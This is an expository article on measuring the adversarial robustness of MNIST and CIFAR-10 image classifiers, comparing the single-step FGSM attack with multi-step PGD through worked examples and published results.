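# Testing the adversarial robustness of image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR: fast attacks compared with multi-step PGD

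## Robust accuracy and why an attack can only bound it

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test images (pictures kept out of training) that it labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is stricter because it requires the label to stay correct even when someone alters the picture slightly to cause an error. To test for it, researchers run a search procedure, called an attack, that looks for a harmful alteration of each test image, and then count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Some attacks need one step of calculation per image and others need thousands. Whether a faster attack can replace a slower one in these tests depends first on what the count means.

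### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates them with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, although the two look identical to people.

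Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough, using only a linear model. The model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. Let the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε*mn*. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels, and even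 a tiny image has hundreds. With random noise, the increases and decreases in the score mostly cancel.

For a neural network, the attacker finds the harmful direction with the same tools that trained the network. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class *y*:

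$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the right one. Its probability is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If a change to the image turns the logits into 3.5, 4 and 1, the loss rises to about 1.0 and the second class wins. Training computes how the loss varies with the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is a list with one entry per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. (The loss is only a stand-in here. The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss can climb some way before another logit overtakes the true one.)

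### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets limits on the attacker. Without limits, an attacker could change the classifier's output just by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a bus. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

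In most tests on small images, the attacker's goal is to make the model output any wrong label. The standard assumption is white-box access, meaning the attacker has the complete model, including all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its workings are public. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

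The attacker's capability is defined by a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, which limits that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a colour image with 3,072 values, moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 forbids that perturbation but lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. A robustness figure therefore has to come with both its norm and its budget.

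Real attackers don't have to stay within either norm's limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, and that a precise limit at least gives researchers something to test.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most tests of this kind use MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges document in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Each is a 28 × 28 grid of grey levels, from 0 for the white background to 255 for black ink. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton document in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 × 32 pixels with three values per pixel. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird,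 cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 1,000 test images of each. Researchers usually divide the pixel values by 255 and state budgets on the resulting scale of 0 to 1.

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their networks at these values in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and the values have hardly changed since. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses 76/255 for MNIST, which is 0.3 rounded down to a whole grey level. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, compared with 20 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

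The MNIST budget is about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget because MNIST images tolerate larger changes. At 0.3, the white background can darken to light grey and the black strokes can fade to dark grey, and a person can usually still read the digit. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink". If the pixels were exactly 0 or 1, rounding each of them at 0.5 would undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, a budget of 8/255 lets a colour value of 128 end up anywhere from 120 to 136, a shift that is hard to notice. Noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues.

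### Robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is a statement about every perturbation within the budget. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, define it as the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly under all perturbations of norm at most ε. For a classifier *c* and *N* test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and with pixel values confined to the range from 0 to 1, this is

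$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\substack{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \\ x_i+\delta \in [0,1]^d}} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

where *d* is the number of pixel values and the bracket equals 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. One bad δ is enough to turn an image's term into 0. The zero perturbation belongs to the allowed set too, so an image that the classifier gets wrong to begin with counts as a failure.

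The allowed set is too large to check point by point. On an 8-bit MNIST image with a budget of 76 grey levels, each of the 784 pixels has at least 77 permitted values, which makes more than 10^1,400 candidate images around a single digit. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare errors. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if one input in a billion causes an error, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting one. Exact verification can prove whether any allowed image causes an error, but it takes too much computation for most networks of practical size, so attacks are the remaining option for those networks.

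An attack *A* takes an image and returns one altered image. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that still get the right label after that particular attack:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[c(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

If the attack stays within the budget, $A(x_i)$ is one of the inputs over which robust accuracy takes the minimum. The minimum cannot exceed the value at any one of these inputs, so accuracy under any such attack, strong or weak, is an upper bound on robust accuracy, RA(ε) ≤ Acc(*A*).

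A successful attack on an image proves that the classifier can be fooled, because anyone can feed it the altered image and check that the label is wrong. A failure means either that no such altered image exists or that this attack missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that a different attack might still fool the model on the same image. Failures are evidence of robustness only when there are many of them, and only after people have tried hard to break the model with attacks suited to it.

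A test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary accuracy, and using more images shrinks the error. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows that a weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is. Adding test images does not reduce this error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) contains both kinds of error, because it saved computing time by testing on a fixed subset of 2,500 of the 10,000 images and cutting the attack from 100 steps to 40. The smaller sample adds a random error of about one percentage point in either direction. The shorter attack can only raise the measured robust accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that it misses some borderline images.

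The overstatement can be large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced that accuracy to below 10% with a stronger attack at the same budget. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

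Since every attack gives an upper bound, the lowest one is the most informative, and it makes the others redundant. Results for a network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by adversarial training show this well. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images, made afresh as the model changes. It amounts to a min–max problem,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

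in which the inner maximum is the attacker's search over the allowed set *S* and the outer minimum is the choice of network weights θ.

Their MNIST network labelled 98.8% of clean test images correctly. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Under PGD, which takes many small steps, it was 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. All four figures under attack are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy. The tightest is 89.3%, and a stronger attack might lower it further. For this reason, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) judges each attack by how close it comes to the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at the same budget. Some models that looked robust under the established attacks turned out to be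 quite fragile.

Even an exact figure for robust accuracy would not show how easily the vulnerable images can be attacked, because it takes the worst case over perturbations but an average over images. A model with 90% robust accuracy might fail on the other 10% of images at the full perturbation budget or at a small fraction of it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticizes standard evaluations for giving no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

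### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on ten images. The classifier gets image 10 wrong without any attack. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3, 4 and 5.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
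| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Worst result per image | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

Robust accuracy on these ten images is at most 40%, because the tester has working adversarial examples for five of them and the classifier misclassified a sixth before any attack. A paper that reported only the stronger of the two attacks would give 60%. The right procedure is to take the worst result for each image, then average over the images.

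Goodfellow calls this attack bundling and shows how much the other order can overstate robustness. With ten images and ten attacks, each of which breaks a different image, accuracy is 90% under each attack alone but 0% under the bundle. Real attacks overlap much more in the images they break. Carlini and colleagues note that accuracy under the single strongest attack is often very close to the combined figure, but they still recommend combining attacks, partly to avoid fruitless arguments when model 1 does better under attack X and model 2 under attack Y.

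Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and keep the best. This is reasonable under white-box access, since the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the model. Goodfellow concedes that bundling is more likely to overstate what an attacker can do when the attacker sees the starting image only at the last moment and has little time.

### A budget at which every classifier must fail

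When pixel values range from 0 to 1, every value lies within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 or more can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must give that square a single label, which can be correct only for images of one class. Robust accuracy at such a budget therefore cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, or roughly 10% on MNIST.

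Mądry and colleagues noticed a published result above this ceiling. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) trained MNIST networks on attacked images and plotted their accuracy against the size of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues read the plot as showing 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That number may be the correct accuracy under the attack used, but it overestimates robust accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and we can know this without access to the network.

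The problem is the attack, because Shaham and colleagues measured accuracy at each budget with only the one-step fast method. That step moves a pixel by the full 0.7, so a pixel that starts at 0 or 1 overshoots middle grey. Setting every pixel to middle grey would have been a stronger attack, and it requires no gradient or knowledge of the model.

Robust accuracy is still well defined at a budget of 0.7, but it no longer measures anything of interest, because a person could not name the digit in the grey square either. It measures a classifier's faults only when the budget is small enough that the change preserves the true label. The budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 are meant to be that small.

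## The single-step attack FGSM and the multi-step attack PGD

FGSM (fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) both search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. FGSM computes the gradient only once, which would be enough if the loss were linear, while PGD recomputes it after every small step.

### Deriving FGSM from a linear loss

Let *x* be an image with *d* pixel values and *y* its true label, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss at *x*. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

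$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can't change *L*(*x*, *y*), so only the sum matters. It has the same form as the score of a linear model, with the gradient entries in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice is therefore again to change every pixel by ε in the direction of its entry's sign. This gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

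$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient of the loss is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.092. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is forty times smaller. This is the best linear step under the ℓ∞ norm because each pixel has its own limit, so moving the third pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the pixels together, so the best linear step is proportional to the gradient, and nearly all the change goes into the first pixel.

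Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so testers clip the result to that range. The clipped image still maximizes the linear approximation, since each pixel moves to whichever end of its permitted range raises the sum.

If the loss really is linear in the pixel values, the approximation is an equality and FGSM returns the worst perturbation in the whole allowed set. The same is true when the loss is an increasing function of a linear score. Logistic regression, which separates two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, is a case of this. Its loss is

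$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\big)$$

with one weight per pixel in *w* and a constant *b*. The loss rises whenever −*y*(*w*·*x*) rises, so the worst perturbation is −ε*y* sign(*w*), the same for every image in a class. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the MNIST 3s and 7s. Their model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% of the images after FGSM had altered them with a budget of 0.25. A thousand gradient steps at that budget could not have added a single error. With three or more classes the guarantee disappears, because the loss then depends on several sets of weights and usually no single perturbation lines up with all of them.

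### Applying FGSM to neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close to linear. Many consist of rectified linear units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero for a negative one, so the network is piecewise linear. Designers favour such components because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation derived for a linear model to cause errors in neural networks too, and it did. They tested FGSM on undefended maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM made one such network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. With a budget of 0.1, it made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that budget isn't directly comparable with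 today's 8/255.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption of linearity. It found many linear patches between an image and its FGSM version, more than in random directions, and concluded that the assumption is false. This conclusion seems too strong when applied to FGSM. A network is still nearly linear along a path that crosses many patches if their slopes are similar, and FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient entries to stay the same along that path.

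Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, discourage using FGSM because it works only to the extent that the gradient at the image predicts how the model behaves nearby. Carlini and colleagues add that FGSM began as a demonstration that networks are close to linear, and that its inventors never intended it as a strong test of robustness.

### Taking many small steps

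Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM by applying it repeatedly with a small step. They called this the basic iterative method. PGD as Mądry and colleagues ran it is nearly identical, except that it starts from a random point near the image. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

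where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. A run goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Return any pixel value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
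5. Go back to the gradient computation, until the run has used its set number of steps.

With a single step of size ε from the original image, PGD is the same as FGSM.

Projection is simple under the ℓ∞ norm because it treats each pixel separately. At a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 colour value that started at 128 can rise to at most 136. If a step raises it from 135 to 137, projection brings it back to 136. A value that started at 3 can't go below 0. Under the ℓ2 norm, projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

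The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading, because gradient descent normally lowers a function and the attack raises the loss. It performs descent only on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2024) also calls the name incorrect in a set of lecture slides, and notes that practitioners prefer several steps of FGSM to a method that uses the gradient itself.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) notes that taking the sign discards the magnitudes of the gradient entries, which might have helped the attack. The signed version has still remained the usual choice for ℓ∞ budgets, partly because it makes the step size easier to choose, as Mądry and colleagues remark. Raw gradients vary greatly in size from image to image, while a signed step always moves each pixel by α.

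### A two-pixel example

The difference between one step and several is visible on an image with just two pixels. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1. (A real budget would be far smaller, but only the shape of the loss matters here.) Suppose that the loss is

$$L(a,b) = a + 0.5\,b - 1.5\,ab$$

and that the classifier gives a wrong label when the loss exceeds 1. The unperturbed image has a loss of 0. The gradient is (1 − 1.5*b*, 0.5 − 1.5*a*), which equals (1, 0.5) at the start.

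Both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss of 1.5 there, which would be enough. The true loss is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the attack fails. The term −1.5*ab* has no effect on the gradient at the start, but at (1, 1) it cancels the entire gain. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, because the loss at a point (*t*, *t*) is 1.5*t* − 1.5*t*², which never exceeds 0.375.

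PGD with a step size of 0.5 starts in the same direction and then turns:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point reached | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 0 | right |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | right |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.25) | (1, 0) | 1 | right |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | wrong |
| 4 | (1.75, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | wrong |

At (0.5, 0.5) the second gradient entry is now negative, so PGD starts lowering *b* while still raising *a*. The third step would raise *a* to 1.5, but projection returns it to 1. The attack first succeeds at this step, because the loss of exactly 1 after the second step is not quite enough. PGD ends at the worst possible perturbation. The loss is linear in each pixel separately, so its maximum over the square must be at a corner, and the losses at the four corners are 0, 2, 1 and −3.

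Real networks behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss of CIFAR-10 networks along straight lines from five images to their FGSM and PGD versions. The loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM version close to the original image, but PGD always reached the higher loss near the edge of the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and accuracy then stayed at about the same level until the budget reached 32 on the scale of 0 to 255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Larger budgets barely helped FGSM because it had to change every pixel by the full budget, in a direction chosen at the original image. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48.

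### Step size, number of steps and starting point

An FGSM attack has no settings apart from the budget. PGD has several, and a poor choice can weaken it considerably.

Together, the steps must be able to move a pixel to any value in its allowed range. Starting from the original image, this requires a distance of up to ε. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps when ε is 8. After a random start, the distance can be up to 2ε, because a pixel may start at one end of its range and need to reach the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore used 40 steps of size ε/40 without random starts and 2ε/40 with them.

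By this standard, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network was slightly short. Its seven steps of 2 covered a distance of 14, out of a full range of 16 at a budget of 8. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01, which covered 0.4 out of a full range of 0.6. The MNIST shortfall matters less than it seems because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a background pixel at 0 can only move between 0 and 0.3.

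Steps can also be too large. Suppose PGD starts the two-pixel example from (0, 0.2) with a step size of 0.5. Both gradient entries are positive there, so PGD moves to (0.5, 0.7), where both are negative, and then moves back. It alternates between these two points forever, and the loss never exceeds 0.325. With a step size of 0.1, a run from the same point passes through (0.4, 0.6), turns towards the right corner and succeeds at the eleventh step. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single image, and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not move mostly in the intended direction.

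There is no formula for the best step size. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on its own CIFAR-10 model and chose 0.01. It also checked the model's label at every step of every run and counted an image as correct only if the label was never wrong. This is stricter than checking only the last image of each run, since a later step can undo an attack's earlier success.

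How many steps are enough depends on the step size, the budget and the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack finds more errors. If it does, the original number was too small. Doldo and colleagues also say that the estimate may need thousands of steps to become accurate, which takes correspondingly more computation.

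More steps do not help a run that has reached a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at every permitted point nearby. The two-pixel loss has one at (−1, 1), where its value is 1. A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.8) goes to that corner and stays there, and the classifier still gives the right label. Only a new run from a different starting point can find the error, so testers use restarts, running the attack several times from random points and keeping the worst result for each image. Papers usually count the first run, so "20 restarts" means 20 runs. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have proved effective.

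In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) measured how these settings affect accuracy. They adversarially trained networks, then attacked them on 1,000 test images from each dataset. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 (twice the usual value) on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 65.7% |
| Common PGD settings, one run | 95.2% (40 steps of 0.01) | 16.0% (10 steps of 2/255) |
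| Larger and more numerous steps, one run | 92.7% (200 steps of about 0.2) | 7.6% (400 steps of 4/255) |
| The same, with restarts | 88.0% (10,000 runs) | 6.7% (100 runs) |

On CIFAR-10, taking more and larger steps more than halved the accuracy, and restarts then reduced it only a little further. On MNIST, restarts had the larger effect, though it took 10,000 of them. The experiment does not separate the effects of step size and number of steps, because both changed together. It does show that readers learn little about an attack's strength from a label such as "PGD" unless they also know the step size, the number of steps and the number of runs.

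### FGSM and PGD on the 2017 networks

The accuracies Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 were for years the standard comparison between the two attacks. They trained their MNIST network against 40-step PGD and their CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD. The third column below converts each accuracy into the share of test images the network misclassified.

| Attack | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
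| **MNIST, budget 0.3** | | |
| None | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| **CIFAR-10, budget 8/255** | | |
| None | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 54.2% |

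Later attacks have produced lower accuracies than these. Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of the released versions of the two networks to 88.50% and 44.04%.

On MNIST, the network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. Its error rate under FGSM was therefore 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% under PGD. These error rates understate the difference between the attacks, because the network misclassified 1.2% of the images without any attack. If those images stayed misclassified under both attacks, FGSM added errors on 3.2% of the images and PGD on 9.5%, about three times as many.

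The gap in measured accuracy between FGSM and the strongest PGD attack is 10.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on MNIST, so FGSM is worse on CIFAR-10 for estimating robust accuracy. But FGSM found 81% as many errors as PGD on CIFAR-10 and only 41% as many on MNIST, so it is worse on MNIST for finding vulnerable images.

The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is larger for networks without adversarial training. The same CIFAR-10 architecture, trained only on clean images, had an accuracy of 95.2% without an attack, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. FGSM was enough to show that this network was not robust, but it failed on about a third of the test images, most of which were vulnerable to PGD.

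Mądry and colleagues also tried adding a small random perturbation before FGSM's single gradient step, but this did not always strengthen the attack. Accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1% on the network trained on clean images, but rose from 56.1% to 60.3% on the network trained against PGD.

### The case for PGD as the strongest first-order attack

PGD found more errors than FGSM in all of these comparisons, but another attack might find more errors than PGD. In theory, the loss of a neural network can have many local maxima within the budget, and a method that follows gradients can get stuck at any of them. Mądry and colleagues investigated how much this matters in practice.

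One experiment used five images each from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets. For every image, PGD started from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran from each until the loss stopped rising. The experiment covered both a network trained on clean images and an adversarially trained one, for two million runs in all.

For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In smaller sets of 20 runs, the loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps.

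The runs ended at many separate maxima with similar loss, so it hardly mattered which one a run reached. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the perturbations were at angles of nearly 90° to one another. Halfway between two maxima, the loss was lower than at either, though still well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. FGSM could not have found these, because the linear approximation it relies on predicts that they will lower the loss.

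From these observations, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They considered this a valuable guarantee because nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients. They compared it to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it.

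The experiment supports the conjecture only in part. Mądry and colleagues say it does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, but argue that such maxima must at least be hard to find. Random starts are a weak way to look for them. If the starting points that lead to a higher maximum make up one part in 100,000 of the allowed set, then 100,000 random starts will miss all of them 37% of the time. An attack that chose its starting points more cleverly might find one. The sample of images was also very small. Even if 45% of a dataset's images had outliers, five images picked at random would all lack them about one time in twenty.

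Runs with similar final losses can still end in different labels. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that the true class has a probability below 10%, so some other class must have a higher one. A loss below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier must predict it. Between these values, the label depends on how the other nine classes share the rest, and a small difference in loss can change it. The starting point did matter for some MNIST images. Accuracy fell from 93.2% with one run of 40-step PGD to 90.4% with 20 runs, so on at least 2.8% of the test images some runs succeeded and others failed.

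The clustering also depends on the network. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 runs per image on an MNIST network that had a different defence. On some images, only a good starting point led to a high loss. Mądry and colleagues found no outliers in the networks they examined in 2017, but a tester can't assume the same for a new model.

As further evidence, Mądry and colleagues reported that their networks also withstood a wide range of other attacks. Most of these were not independent tests of the conjecture. Some used adversarial images made on a different network, which are usually less harmful. Others used a loss function from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner but still maximised it with PGD. A targeted variant, which aims for a particular wrong class, did slightly better than ordinary PGD with the same number of steps, reducing MNIST accuracy to 92.7%, compared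 with 93.2%.

In *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a second network trained in the same way. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.62%, and later attacks, some of them also first-order, reduced it to about 88%. Whether that refutes the conjecture depends on how large a difference counts as "significantly better", which Mądry and colleagues did not specify.

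## What a single-step result can stand in for

FGSM misses many of the errors that PGD finds, but a tester may not need all of them. Researchers use fast attacks to estimate a model's robust accuracy, to rank several models by robustness, and to check whether a model is weak at all. An FGSM result can show whether a model is weak even if it greatly overestimates the model's robust accuracy.

### What failing and passing FGSM prove

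Low accuracy under FGSM is enough to show that a model is not robust, whatever its architecture or training. Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a model with 20% accuracy under FGSM has a robust accuracy of at most 20%. A tester who only wants to know whether such a model is robust can stop after one step.

High accuracy under FGSM does not show that a model is robust. The number of errors FGSM misses depends on the kind of model and can't be determined from the FGSM result alone.

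Testers can reduce computation by running FGSM first, rejecting the models that fail, and running multi-step PGD only on the rest. If half of the models fail FGSM and PGD takes 1,000 steps, this approach averages about 501 gradients per image per model, compared with 1,000 for running PGD on every model.

### The argument from linearity

Estimating a level or an order from FGSM takes a longer argument, with three premises:

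1. The loss is nearly linear within the budget.
2. FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a linear loss.
3. Whatever error remains is similar for all the models in the comparison.

FGSM is exact for linear losses, so if a model's loss is nearly linear, its accuracy under FGSM must be close to its robust accuracy. Estimating robust accuracy requires this closeness, but ranking models requires only that FGSM's estimates be off by similar amounts. FGSM could overstate every model's robust accuracy by 20 percentage points and still rank them correctly.

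FGSM is exact for a linear loss, but a network whose logits are linear in its pixels can still have a non-linear loss, because the loss applies softmax to the logits. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, which an attack can change by any amount *a* between −1 and 1. The true class has a logit of 0, and the two wrong classes have logits of *a* − 2 and −5*a* − 4. At *a* = 0 the loss rises as *a* increases, because the wrong class with the higher logit dominates the gradient. FGSM therefore moves to *a* = 1, where the wrong logits are −1 and −9 and the label is still right. At *a* = −1 they are −3 and 1, and the label is wrong. PGD from the original image fails in the same way. From a random starting point it succeeds just under half the time, since the gradient changes sign at about *a* = −0.07.

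### When the loss is nearly linear

How good the linear approximation is depends on the budget. Let *s* be FGSM's pattern of signs, *g* the gradient and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. For a smooth loss,

$$L(x+\varepsilon s) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\, g^{\top}s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top} H s$$

Halving the perturbation budget halves the linear term but quarters the curvature term. ReLU networks have kinks instead of smooth curvature, but a shorter step also crosses fewer kinks.

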